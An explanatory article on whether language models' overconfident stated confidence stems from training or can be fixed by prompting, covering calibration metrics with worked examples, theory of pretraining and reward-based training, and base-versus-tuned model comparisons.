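# Whether language models' miscalibration comes from training or can be fixed by prompting

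## What calibration is and what the dispute is about

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It may state its confidence in an answer ("I am 90% sure"), or the confidence may appear only in the probabilities it computes while producing the answer. Calibration is the match between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A reader, or software that acts on the answer, can then use the number to decide what to check.

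The confidence that language models state in their answers is often too high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from each of three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below one half, and the models gave high confidence to wrong answers as well as right ones. The dispute is about the cause of this overconfidence. Training may create it or fail to remove it, in which case only different training will fix it. Or the model may have a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right that the usual question doesn't elicit, in which case a better prompt will be enough. The problem may also fade as models become more capable.

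Developers publish little that would settle this dispute. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often work with small models whose weights are public.

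### Ten answers, scored by hand

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches to each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
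| 9 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers compute it by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 40% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins.

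Real confidences take many values, so the choice of bins affects the ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten for the same set of scores on 842 questions.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it needs no bins. The last column of the table adds up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that said 50% every time would get 0.25.

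What recommends the Brier score is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the model's stated probability, *q*. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals the true probability, *p*, so both overconfidence and underconfidence worsen the expected score.

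ECE does not have this property. If we replace the confidence for each of the same ten answers with 60%, the model's overall accuracy, all ten fall into one bin with a gap of zero, so the ECE is also zero. But the confidences no longer help us decide which answers to check, because right and wrong answers have the same one.

The flat 60% lacks discrimination, the power of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. With a flat 60%, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

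The Brier score takes in both properties, and a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 pulls them apart. Group the answers by stated confidence. In group *k* there are *n*ₖ answers, the stated confidence is *c*ₖ and the accuracy is *a*ₖ; overall there are *N* answers with accuracy *ā*. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

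*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the derivation. Within a group, the average squared error is (*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² plus the variance of the outcomes, *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ). The average of that variance over the groups equals the variance of all the outcomes, *ā*(1 − *ā*), minus the variance of the group accuracies.

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution improves the score when a model's confident answers are right more often than its doubtful ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way.

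| Confidence attached to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as stated | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% in place of 90%, 40% in place of 60% | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the flat one, even though its ECE is far worse. The last row is better than either because it corrects the two numbers without changing the order of the answers.

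Something close to this happened when Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence (apparently after a recalibration step) with the agreement among repeated answers. They used the same 842 questions for both, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It did well on ECE by staying near the average, and never went above 50% in nine of the ten groups of questions.

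The uncertainty term matters in comparisons between weak and strong models because it falls from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to under 0.05 at 95%. A stronger model can therefore get a much better Brier score with no improvement in calibration or discrimination.

### Where the confidence comes from

All of these measures need a confidence number to start from, and there are three main places to get one.

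Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. Tokens are words or parts of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

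Sampling confidence is the share of answers that agree in meaning when the model is asked the same question many times. If seven out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. This method requires several full answers for every question. Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a hybrid method called P(True). The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true".

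A model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured both on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, got 23% of them right. Its token probabilities had a respectable ECE of 0.085, but its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.625. All five main models in the study were worse calibrated in stated confidence than in token probabilities on this exam, although Gemma-3-4B was poor in both (0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probabilities). On easier tests the difference mostly disappeared or reversed, so it isn't safe to assume that token probabilities are better calibrated in general.

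Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five open models and four question sets. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which also asked for a confidence. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the change of context had reordered the answers as well as raising their scores. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token or verbalized confidence had the lower ECE. Earlier studies disagree about which is better, and Kim and Kang give good reason to suspect that part of the disagreement comes from the different contexts in which the studies measured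 token confidence.

A model's confidence may also refer either to the one answer it gave or to its chance of solving the question over repeated attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out the difference in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. If a model solves a question in 60 of 100 attempts and states 60% each time, its estimate of its success rate has no error. Scored against the individual attempts, its average Brier score is 0.24, all of which is the variance of the outcomes (0.6 × 0.4). Confidence measured by sampling tracks the success rate, whereas a person reading one answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be correct.

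That reader usually has only the stated number, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, because chat products do not display token probabilities. Most of the dispute is therefore about verbalized confidence. Evidence from the other two kinds of confidence is indirectly relevant because it suggests what the model might have been able to state.

### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably behave as an assistant, so developers turn it into one through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).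 In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check. A common procedure, which Wang and colleagues describe, samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does, to make the answers with above-average scores more likely. All these stages change the weights, but a prompt does not.

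The score in this last stage is usually a binary correctness reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model was 90% or 10% confident. Developers can instead choose a reward that depends on confidence. RLCR, for example, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the binary reward, so a right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

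### Three views, and what would tell them apart

On the training view, miscalibration comes from the training objective. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense hold a strong form of this view, in which base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and post-training makes their calibration worse even as accuracy improves. They also cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. A weaker form claims only that no stage of training rewarded accurate statements of confidence, so nothing corrected a habit of saying "95%". Both forms imply that a prompt can change the confidence numbers a model gives without fixing the underlying problem, but only the strong form implies that a base model should be better calibrated than the assistant built from it.

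On the prompting view, the model already has a usable level of confidence, and the right prompt can elicit it. The usual reference is Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that the stated confidence of RLHF-trained models can be better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. A newer argument for the premise relies on models' internal activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites simple classifiers that read these activations and reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated confidence is close to chance. The paper calls the poor stated confidence a "readout failure".

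The capability view is that better models will be better calibrated without anyone aiming for it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* provided early evidence for this view, finding that larger models are well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) lean the same way in *Confidence Bench*, but note that newer models are not always better. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) concludes that scale does not cure miscalibration.

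Each view implies something different about what happens when one thing changes and the rest stays put.

| | A new prompt, same weights | A reward that scores confidence | A stronger model, same kind of training and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training view | The numbers shift, but a gap remains or comes back on other tests | The gap closes | Stated confidence stays high; the gap narrows only as accuracy climbs towards it |
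| Prompting view | The gap closes, and discrimination rises to the level of the model's other signals | Little gain over the best prompt | The underlying estimate improves, but a poor question still hides it |
| Capability view | Matters less and less as models improve | Adds little in the strongest models | The gap closes and discrimination rises |

All of these tests need to measure calibration (ECE) separately from discrimination (AUROC). A prompt that tells the model to be more modest may lower its confidence in every answer by twenty points. This lowers ECE on a hard test but can raise it on an easy one, and it leaves AUROC unchanged on both. To support the view that prompting can fix miscalibration, a prompt would have to produce a benefit that carries over from hard questions to easy ones, or separate right answers from wrong ones better than before.

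A stronger model can have a lower ECE without being better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model states 90% for everything and its accuracy improves from 50% to 85%, its ECE drops from 0.40 to 0.05 while its AUROC stays at 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task it tried, and attributes the larger models' better ECE to accuracy rising towards a fixed number. The effect of scale also depends on the kind of confidence measured. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no correlation between the capability of base models and how well their confidence in the meaning of an answer is calibrated, though it notes that earlier work on multiple-choice questions did find gains with scale.

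The two views are also less exclusive than the table suggests. A model could have a good internal estimate of its own accuracy without having been rewarded for reporting it. The prompting view would then be right that the estimate exists, and the training view would be right that the remedy is training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* combines the views in this way, describing the problem as one of readout and trying to solve it by training. Evidence of an internal signal therefore does not, by itself, decide between the two. Support for the prompting view would have to come from a prompt that gets the model to report the signal.

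Rescaling is a remedy that belongs to neither side of the dispute. It leaves the model and the prompt unchanged and adjusts the scores with a correction fitted on answers already marked right or wrong. The last row of the worked example, which replaces 90% with 80% and 60% with 40%, is a rescaling, but it makes calibration look better than it would on new answers because it was fitted to the same answers it scores. Weather forecasters have long known this method, and Zhu and Ebert observe in their notes on verifying forecasts that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

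Rescaling a model's confidence scores can greatly reduce their error. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, whether it could answer each question in SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall, and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. The Brier score, which compared this confidence with the model's actual success rate, was 0.601, about twice as bad as random numbers would score. Isotonic regression, a rescaling that never reverses the order of two scores, reduced it to 0.028. On a hard test, a correction can achieve much of such a gain just by lowering confidence to match how rarely the model is right.

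Yang and colleagues count the corrected scores as training-based because the correction needs answers marked right or wrong, though it doesn't change the model's weights. The best correction also varies between datasets. Temperature scaling, another form of rescaling, adjusts all the scores by a single factor, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports that the best factor for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are designed to mislead.

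## What the training objectives reward, in theory

For each stage of training, we can work out what a model would do if it perfectly optimized the objective. The result is fairly clear for the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but much less clear for the confidence it states in words.

### Predicting the next token

The first stage of training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in the training text. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each possible next token its true probability. When the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test, this applies to the probability of the whole answer. The effect is less clear when the answer is a sentence, because the confidence we care about is the total probability of all the strings that express the same answer, such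 as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* explains how training on tokens can produce calibration in the meaning of answers. The paper adds up the probabilities of all the strings that give the same answer and takes the highest total as the model's confidence. Sampling confidence estimates this total. Suppose that on the questions where the total is 70%, the most likely answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then easily lower its loss on those questions by multiplying the probability of every string that gives the most likely answer by the same factor, slightly below 1, and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

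If we write the factor as $e^{\tau}$, the average loss on these questions changes by

$$\ln(0.7\,e^{\tau} + 0.3) - 0.6\,\tau.$$

The first term comes from the rescaling, which affects every question. The second comes from the 60% of questions where the correct text gives the top answer. At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Because the slope isn't zero, some change in τ lowers the loss. The best factor is about 0.64, which reduces the confidence to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. If the accuracy had been 70%, the slope would have been zero, and no factor would have lowered the loss because the curve is convex.

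More generally, the paper proves that a model is calibrated in its top answers if and only if no rule of this kind lowers its loss, including rules that use a different factor for each level of confidence. The proof holds for any way of grouping strings. The paper also proves a version for nearly calibrated models.

The theorem does not say that real models are calibrated. That takes two more steps, and the paper proves neither in full.

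One assumption is that training leaves no improvement the model could easily have learned. The paper cites a weaker result by Błasiok and colleagues (2024), which says that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then training somewhat larger networks to the lowest possible loss leaves none of those corrections worth making. The assumption is plausible for language models because developers watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even if the loss gets worse, and the paper suggests that this is why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

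The other step is to show that the correction is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely overall it has to adjust its very first token. Suppose *a* is the original probability of some next token, and *g* is the chance, given that token, that the finished answer will be the top one. The corrected probability is then proportional to

$$a\,(1 - g + e^{\tau} g).$$

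A model that can compute *g* at every point needs only a little extra arithmetic to make the correction, and the paper proves that a small circuit is enough. The proof shows that a model could represent the correction, but not that it would learn it in training.

These steps lead to the paper's main claim, presented as a heuristic, that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't have to know which answer is right, so researchers can check this condition without grading any answers. They train a small add-on to the model to predict the distribution and measure how close it gets.

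The claim applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so it doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. To be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, a model must also be able to tell them apart, since each may need its own correction. The claim also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Correcting the probabilities of all possible answers would take a much larger family of corrections, too large to learn efficiently from examples.

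Three predictions follow. First, base models that answer directly should be calibrated, whether they answer in a word or a sentence and whatever their size, since the argument doesn't depend on size. Second, reinforcement learning and preference training may break this calibration because they drop the cross-entropy loss that the theorem depends on, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps it. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but doesn't rule it out. Third, step-by-step reasoning may break calibration even in a base model, because it lets the model reach answers that it couldn't have given immediately and therefore can't predict before it starts. The paper's experiments on base and post-trained models mostly agree with all three predictions.

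### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

A calibrated model can still say false things. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows that a model that predicts text well must do so for some facts. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the best prediction for a sentence that gives the date spreads the probability evenly over 365 days. A model that writes such a sentence by sampling from its own predictions will get the date wrong 364 times out of 365, even though 1/365 was the right probability to give each date.

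Their result concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the training data would reveal, such as who ate what for lunch and where. For these, with high probability,

$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{facts seen exactly once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms},$$

where the first two quantities are shares of the model's factual statements and of the facts in the training data. The share seen exactly once matters because of an old estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fifth of the observations in a large sample are of things that turned up only once, then about a fifth of future observations will be of things that the sample missed. A model that matches the statistics of real text will therefore devote about a fifth of its factual statements to facts it has never seen. Since there are far more plausible falsehoods than truths to choose from, almost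 all of those statements will be false.

Kalai and Vempala use calibration in a slightly different sense, which compares a model's output with real text rather than grading its answers to exam questions. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability make up, on average, that same share of real text.

The bound also leaves many errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to get the titles of books and articles wrong, since these usually appear many times in the training data.

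Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They do it by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the task of recognizing one. Imagine a test made up half of valid responses and half of random errors. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any response to which it gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that

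$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{valid responses}}{\text{erroneous responses}} \;-\; \delta,$$

where the fraction uses the largest number of valid responses to any question and the smallest number of erroneous ones. With birthdays that the model has never seen, it can do no better than chance at telling true from false, so it misclassifies about half the test and the bound on its error rate is close to 1.

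The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's own responses and the share of real responses to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales up all the probabilities above the threshold. A large δ would therefore mean that training had missed an easy way to reduce the loss, which is why the paper expects δ to be small after pretraining.

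For arbitrary facts, the paper also gives explicit error terms. If a model trains on a billion examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of a person's birthday, then with 99% probability its error rate is at least about 19% minus δ.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but δ would be large because the training text usually gives a date at that point in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else would never make them.

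*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable whatever the training. It lists all computable models and defines the correct answer to the *n*th question as something other than the *n*th model's answer. Much of the disagreement about inevitability is over whether "I don't know" counts as an error. Here it does, because it doesn't match the answer defined as correct. The argument has little bearing on calibration, since a model could get such questions wrong and still attach a low confidence to its answers. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is always wrong but always states 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error.

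### Maximizing a reward

In preference training and reinforcement learning, the model no longer has to match the probabilities of a body of text. It has to produce answers with a high reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the model doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability for answer *y*, π(*y*) the new probability and *r*(*y*) the reward. The objective is then to maximize

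$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum: each answer's starting probability, multiplied by an exponential factor that grows with its reward.

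This is the same kind of reweighting as in the calibration theorem, where a factor lowered the loss only if the model was already miscalibrated. Here the reward supplies the factor whether or not the starting model was calibrated.

Suppose the starting model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and these are also their chances of being right. A checker rewards each answer with 1 or 0, so over many questions that look alike to the model, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, training on these averages raises the odds in favor of the first answer from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*², or about 11. The model then gives that answer a probability of 0.92, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

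| Starting probability, equal to the chance of being right | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The change makes the model more accurate. It was right 52% of the time when it sampled the two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and now it is right 58% of the time. With no penalty, it would always give the first answer and be right 60% of the time, with a sampling confidence of 100%. So accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse, as claimed in the strong form of the training view. This can happen even when the reward contains no mistake.

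The table also shows that the answers keep their order of probability, so in this simple case the exact probabilities discriminate between right and wrong answers as well as before, and rescaling could repair the calibration. Confidence estimated from a few samples discriminates less well. If we sample ten answers, an answer with a probability of 0.92 comes up all ten times in about 42% of cases, and one with a probability of 0.999 almost always does. When this happens, both get a sampling confidence of 100%, though one started at 0.6 and the other near 0.8.

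*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) summarizes work by Xie and colleagues (2026) that makes the same distinction. According to Lee, they find that models trained by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing cross-entropy, tend towards calibrated confidence. Methods that optimize a reward or a preference (Lee lists PPO, GRPO and DPO) lead to overconfidence through "reward exploitation". That phrase suggests a model taking advantage of flaws in the reward, but in the derivation above, the answer probabilities become overconfident even though the reward is exactly right.

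A flawed reward can also raise stated confidence directly, but only if graders prefer assured wording. Suppose they score an assured answer 0.1 higher than a hesitant one that is equally likely to be right. With β = 0.1, the odds of the assured wording would rise by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention a related risk, that preference training may lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

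### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning with a checker usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and most benchmarks grade the same way. If a model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever a test-taker believes about which answer the grader will accept.

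Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this grading is in ten benchmarks that featured on popular leaderboards in 2025. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for instance, asks a model to fix faults in software, and a model that admits it can't find the fault scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades each response on a ten-point scale. Even there, an unhelpful response may get 3 or 4 points, while one with factual errors may get 5 or 6.

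This survey covers tests, not training rewards. To apply its findings to training, we have to assume that developers train their models, or choose between them, with such test scores in mind. That seems likely, but the survey doesn't measure it.

The paper proposes to change the grading and to say so in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of

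$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and that simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but that doesn't fit its formula.) At a threshold of zero there is no penalty and we are back to binary grading.

Stating the threshold in the instructions matters because a hidden threshold would favor cautious models on some tests and bold ones on others. When the threshold is stated, the same model can do best at every level by answering exactly when its chance of being right is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Evaluators can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence number. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models have it.

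Asking a model to answer only when it knows may not be enough to stop it from guessing. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates. This is a single anecdote, but the prompt set no penalty for a wrong answer, and presumably most of the model's training didn't either.

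These thresholds are closely related to rewards that score confidence. Suppose a model states a confidence *q* and answers only when the threshold *t* is below *q*. Multiplying the score at each threshold by 1 − *t* means that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one loses *q*²/2, which is exactly half the RLCR reward introduced earlier. RLCR's squared error therefore tests a model's confidence at all thresholds, while a stated threshold tests it at only one.

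### Stated confidence is a different matter

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the guessing argument to explain why post-training damages calibration, saying that current training rewards confident guessing. Binary grading does reward guessing, but it ignores stated confidence, so a confident guess gets no more reward than the same guess stated with honest uncertainty.

Suppose that when the starting model gives a particular answer, it adds "95%" three times as often as "70%". Both versions get the same reward, so the formula for the optimum multiplies their probabilities by the same exponential factor, and the ratio stays three to one. Binary reward therefore doesn't change the confidence the model states for a given answer. If the model was giving the same high number for nearly everything, its overconfidence shrinks as its accuracy rises.

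A binary reward could still push stated confidence up in two ways. First, a grader may treat a hedged answer as no answer, and may mark a vague one wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, giving "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. Expressing doubt then loses points, but only because it has replaced the answer or made it vaguer. Second, in practice, a training update that makes a correct response more likely does so for all of its tokens, including the confidence number. If the starting model's correct answers tend to come with higher numbers, the model could start giving high numbers with other answers too, although the objective doesn't reward this.

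A rival explanation is that models give high confidence numbers because they imitate people. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the number that a writer would put after "I am this sure:". Suppose that writers who put 95% are right 95% of the time. A model that predicts their text perfectly also gives 95% in the same situations, but if only 60% of its own answers are right, it is badly overconfident. The pretraining loss can't correct this, because both the answer and the number in the training text come from the writer, and the loss doesn't measure whether the model's own answers are right.

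The calibration theorem holds for any way of grouping strings, so we can group them by the number they state. It then implies that a well-trained base model writes "95%" about as often as that number appears in similar places in the training text. It doesn't imply that 95% of the answers next to that number will be right, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* treats verbalized confidence as outside its scope. Supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation if the example answers come with someone else's confidence.

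The imitation account is inferred from the training objective, not from experiments. It leaves more room for prompting to help than the reward account does, because a prompt changes what kind of text the model is continuing. A model asked to write as a careful forecaster might state lower and more varied confidence levels. But it would be imitating a forecaster's confidence, and the levels would match its own accuracy only if it had some way of relating them to how often it is right.

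The accounts also differ on when inflated confidence should appear. If models learn to state high confidence from human text, a base model should already do so when asked. If the cause is that graders prefer confident answers, stated confidence should rise during preference training. Reinforcement learning with a binary correctness reward should, by itself, have little effect on the confidence a model states for a given answer, but it should make the model's repeated samples agree more often than its accuracy warrants.

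## The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can test the strong form of the training view. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report in support of that view. OpenAI did not release the weights of either version, so later studies have used models whose base and post-trained weights are both public.

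### Six open models, with and without the chat template

Assistants normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, while base models receive plain text. Comparing the two in their usual settings therefore changes both the weights and the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by testing each assistant twice, once with the template and once with the same plain prompt as its base model.

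The models answered questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and each model's confidence was measured from the probabilities it gave the letters A to D.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, plain prompt | Accuracy, tuned, template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
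| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised both accuracy and ECE in all six models. On average, the change in weights raised ECE by 13.1 points, and the template added another 2.7 points. The increase varied widely between models; it was about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 points for Gemma 3 4B.

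The paper says it scores all four options, not only the one the model chose. Each question then gives one confidence in a right answer and three in wrong ones, so the scoring also tests whether options given a 5% probability are right 5% of the time. This method makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose a model gives its choice 97% and each other option 1%, and its choice is right 70% of the time while each of the others is right 10% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.27 for the choice alone, but it averages (0.27 + 3 × 0.09) / 4, or 0.135, over all four options.

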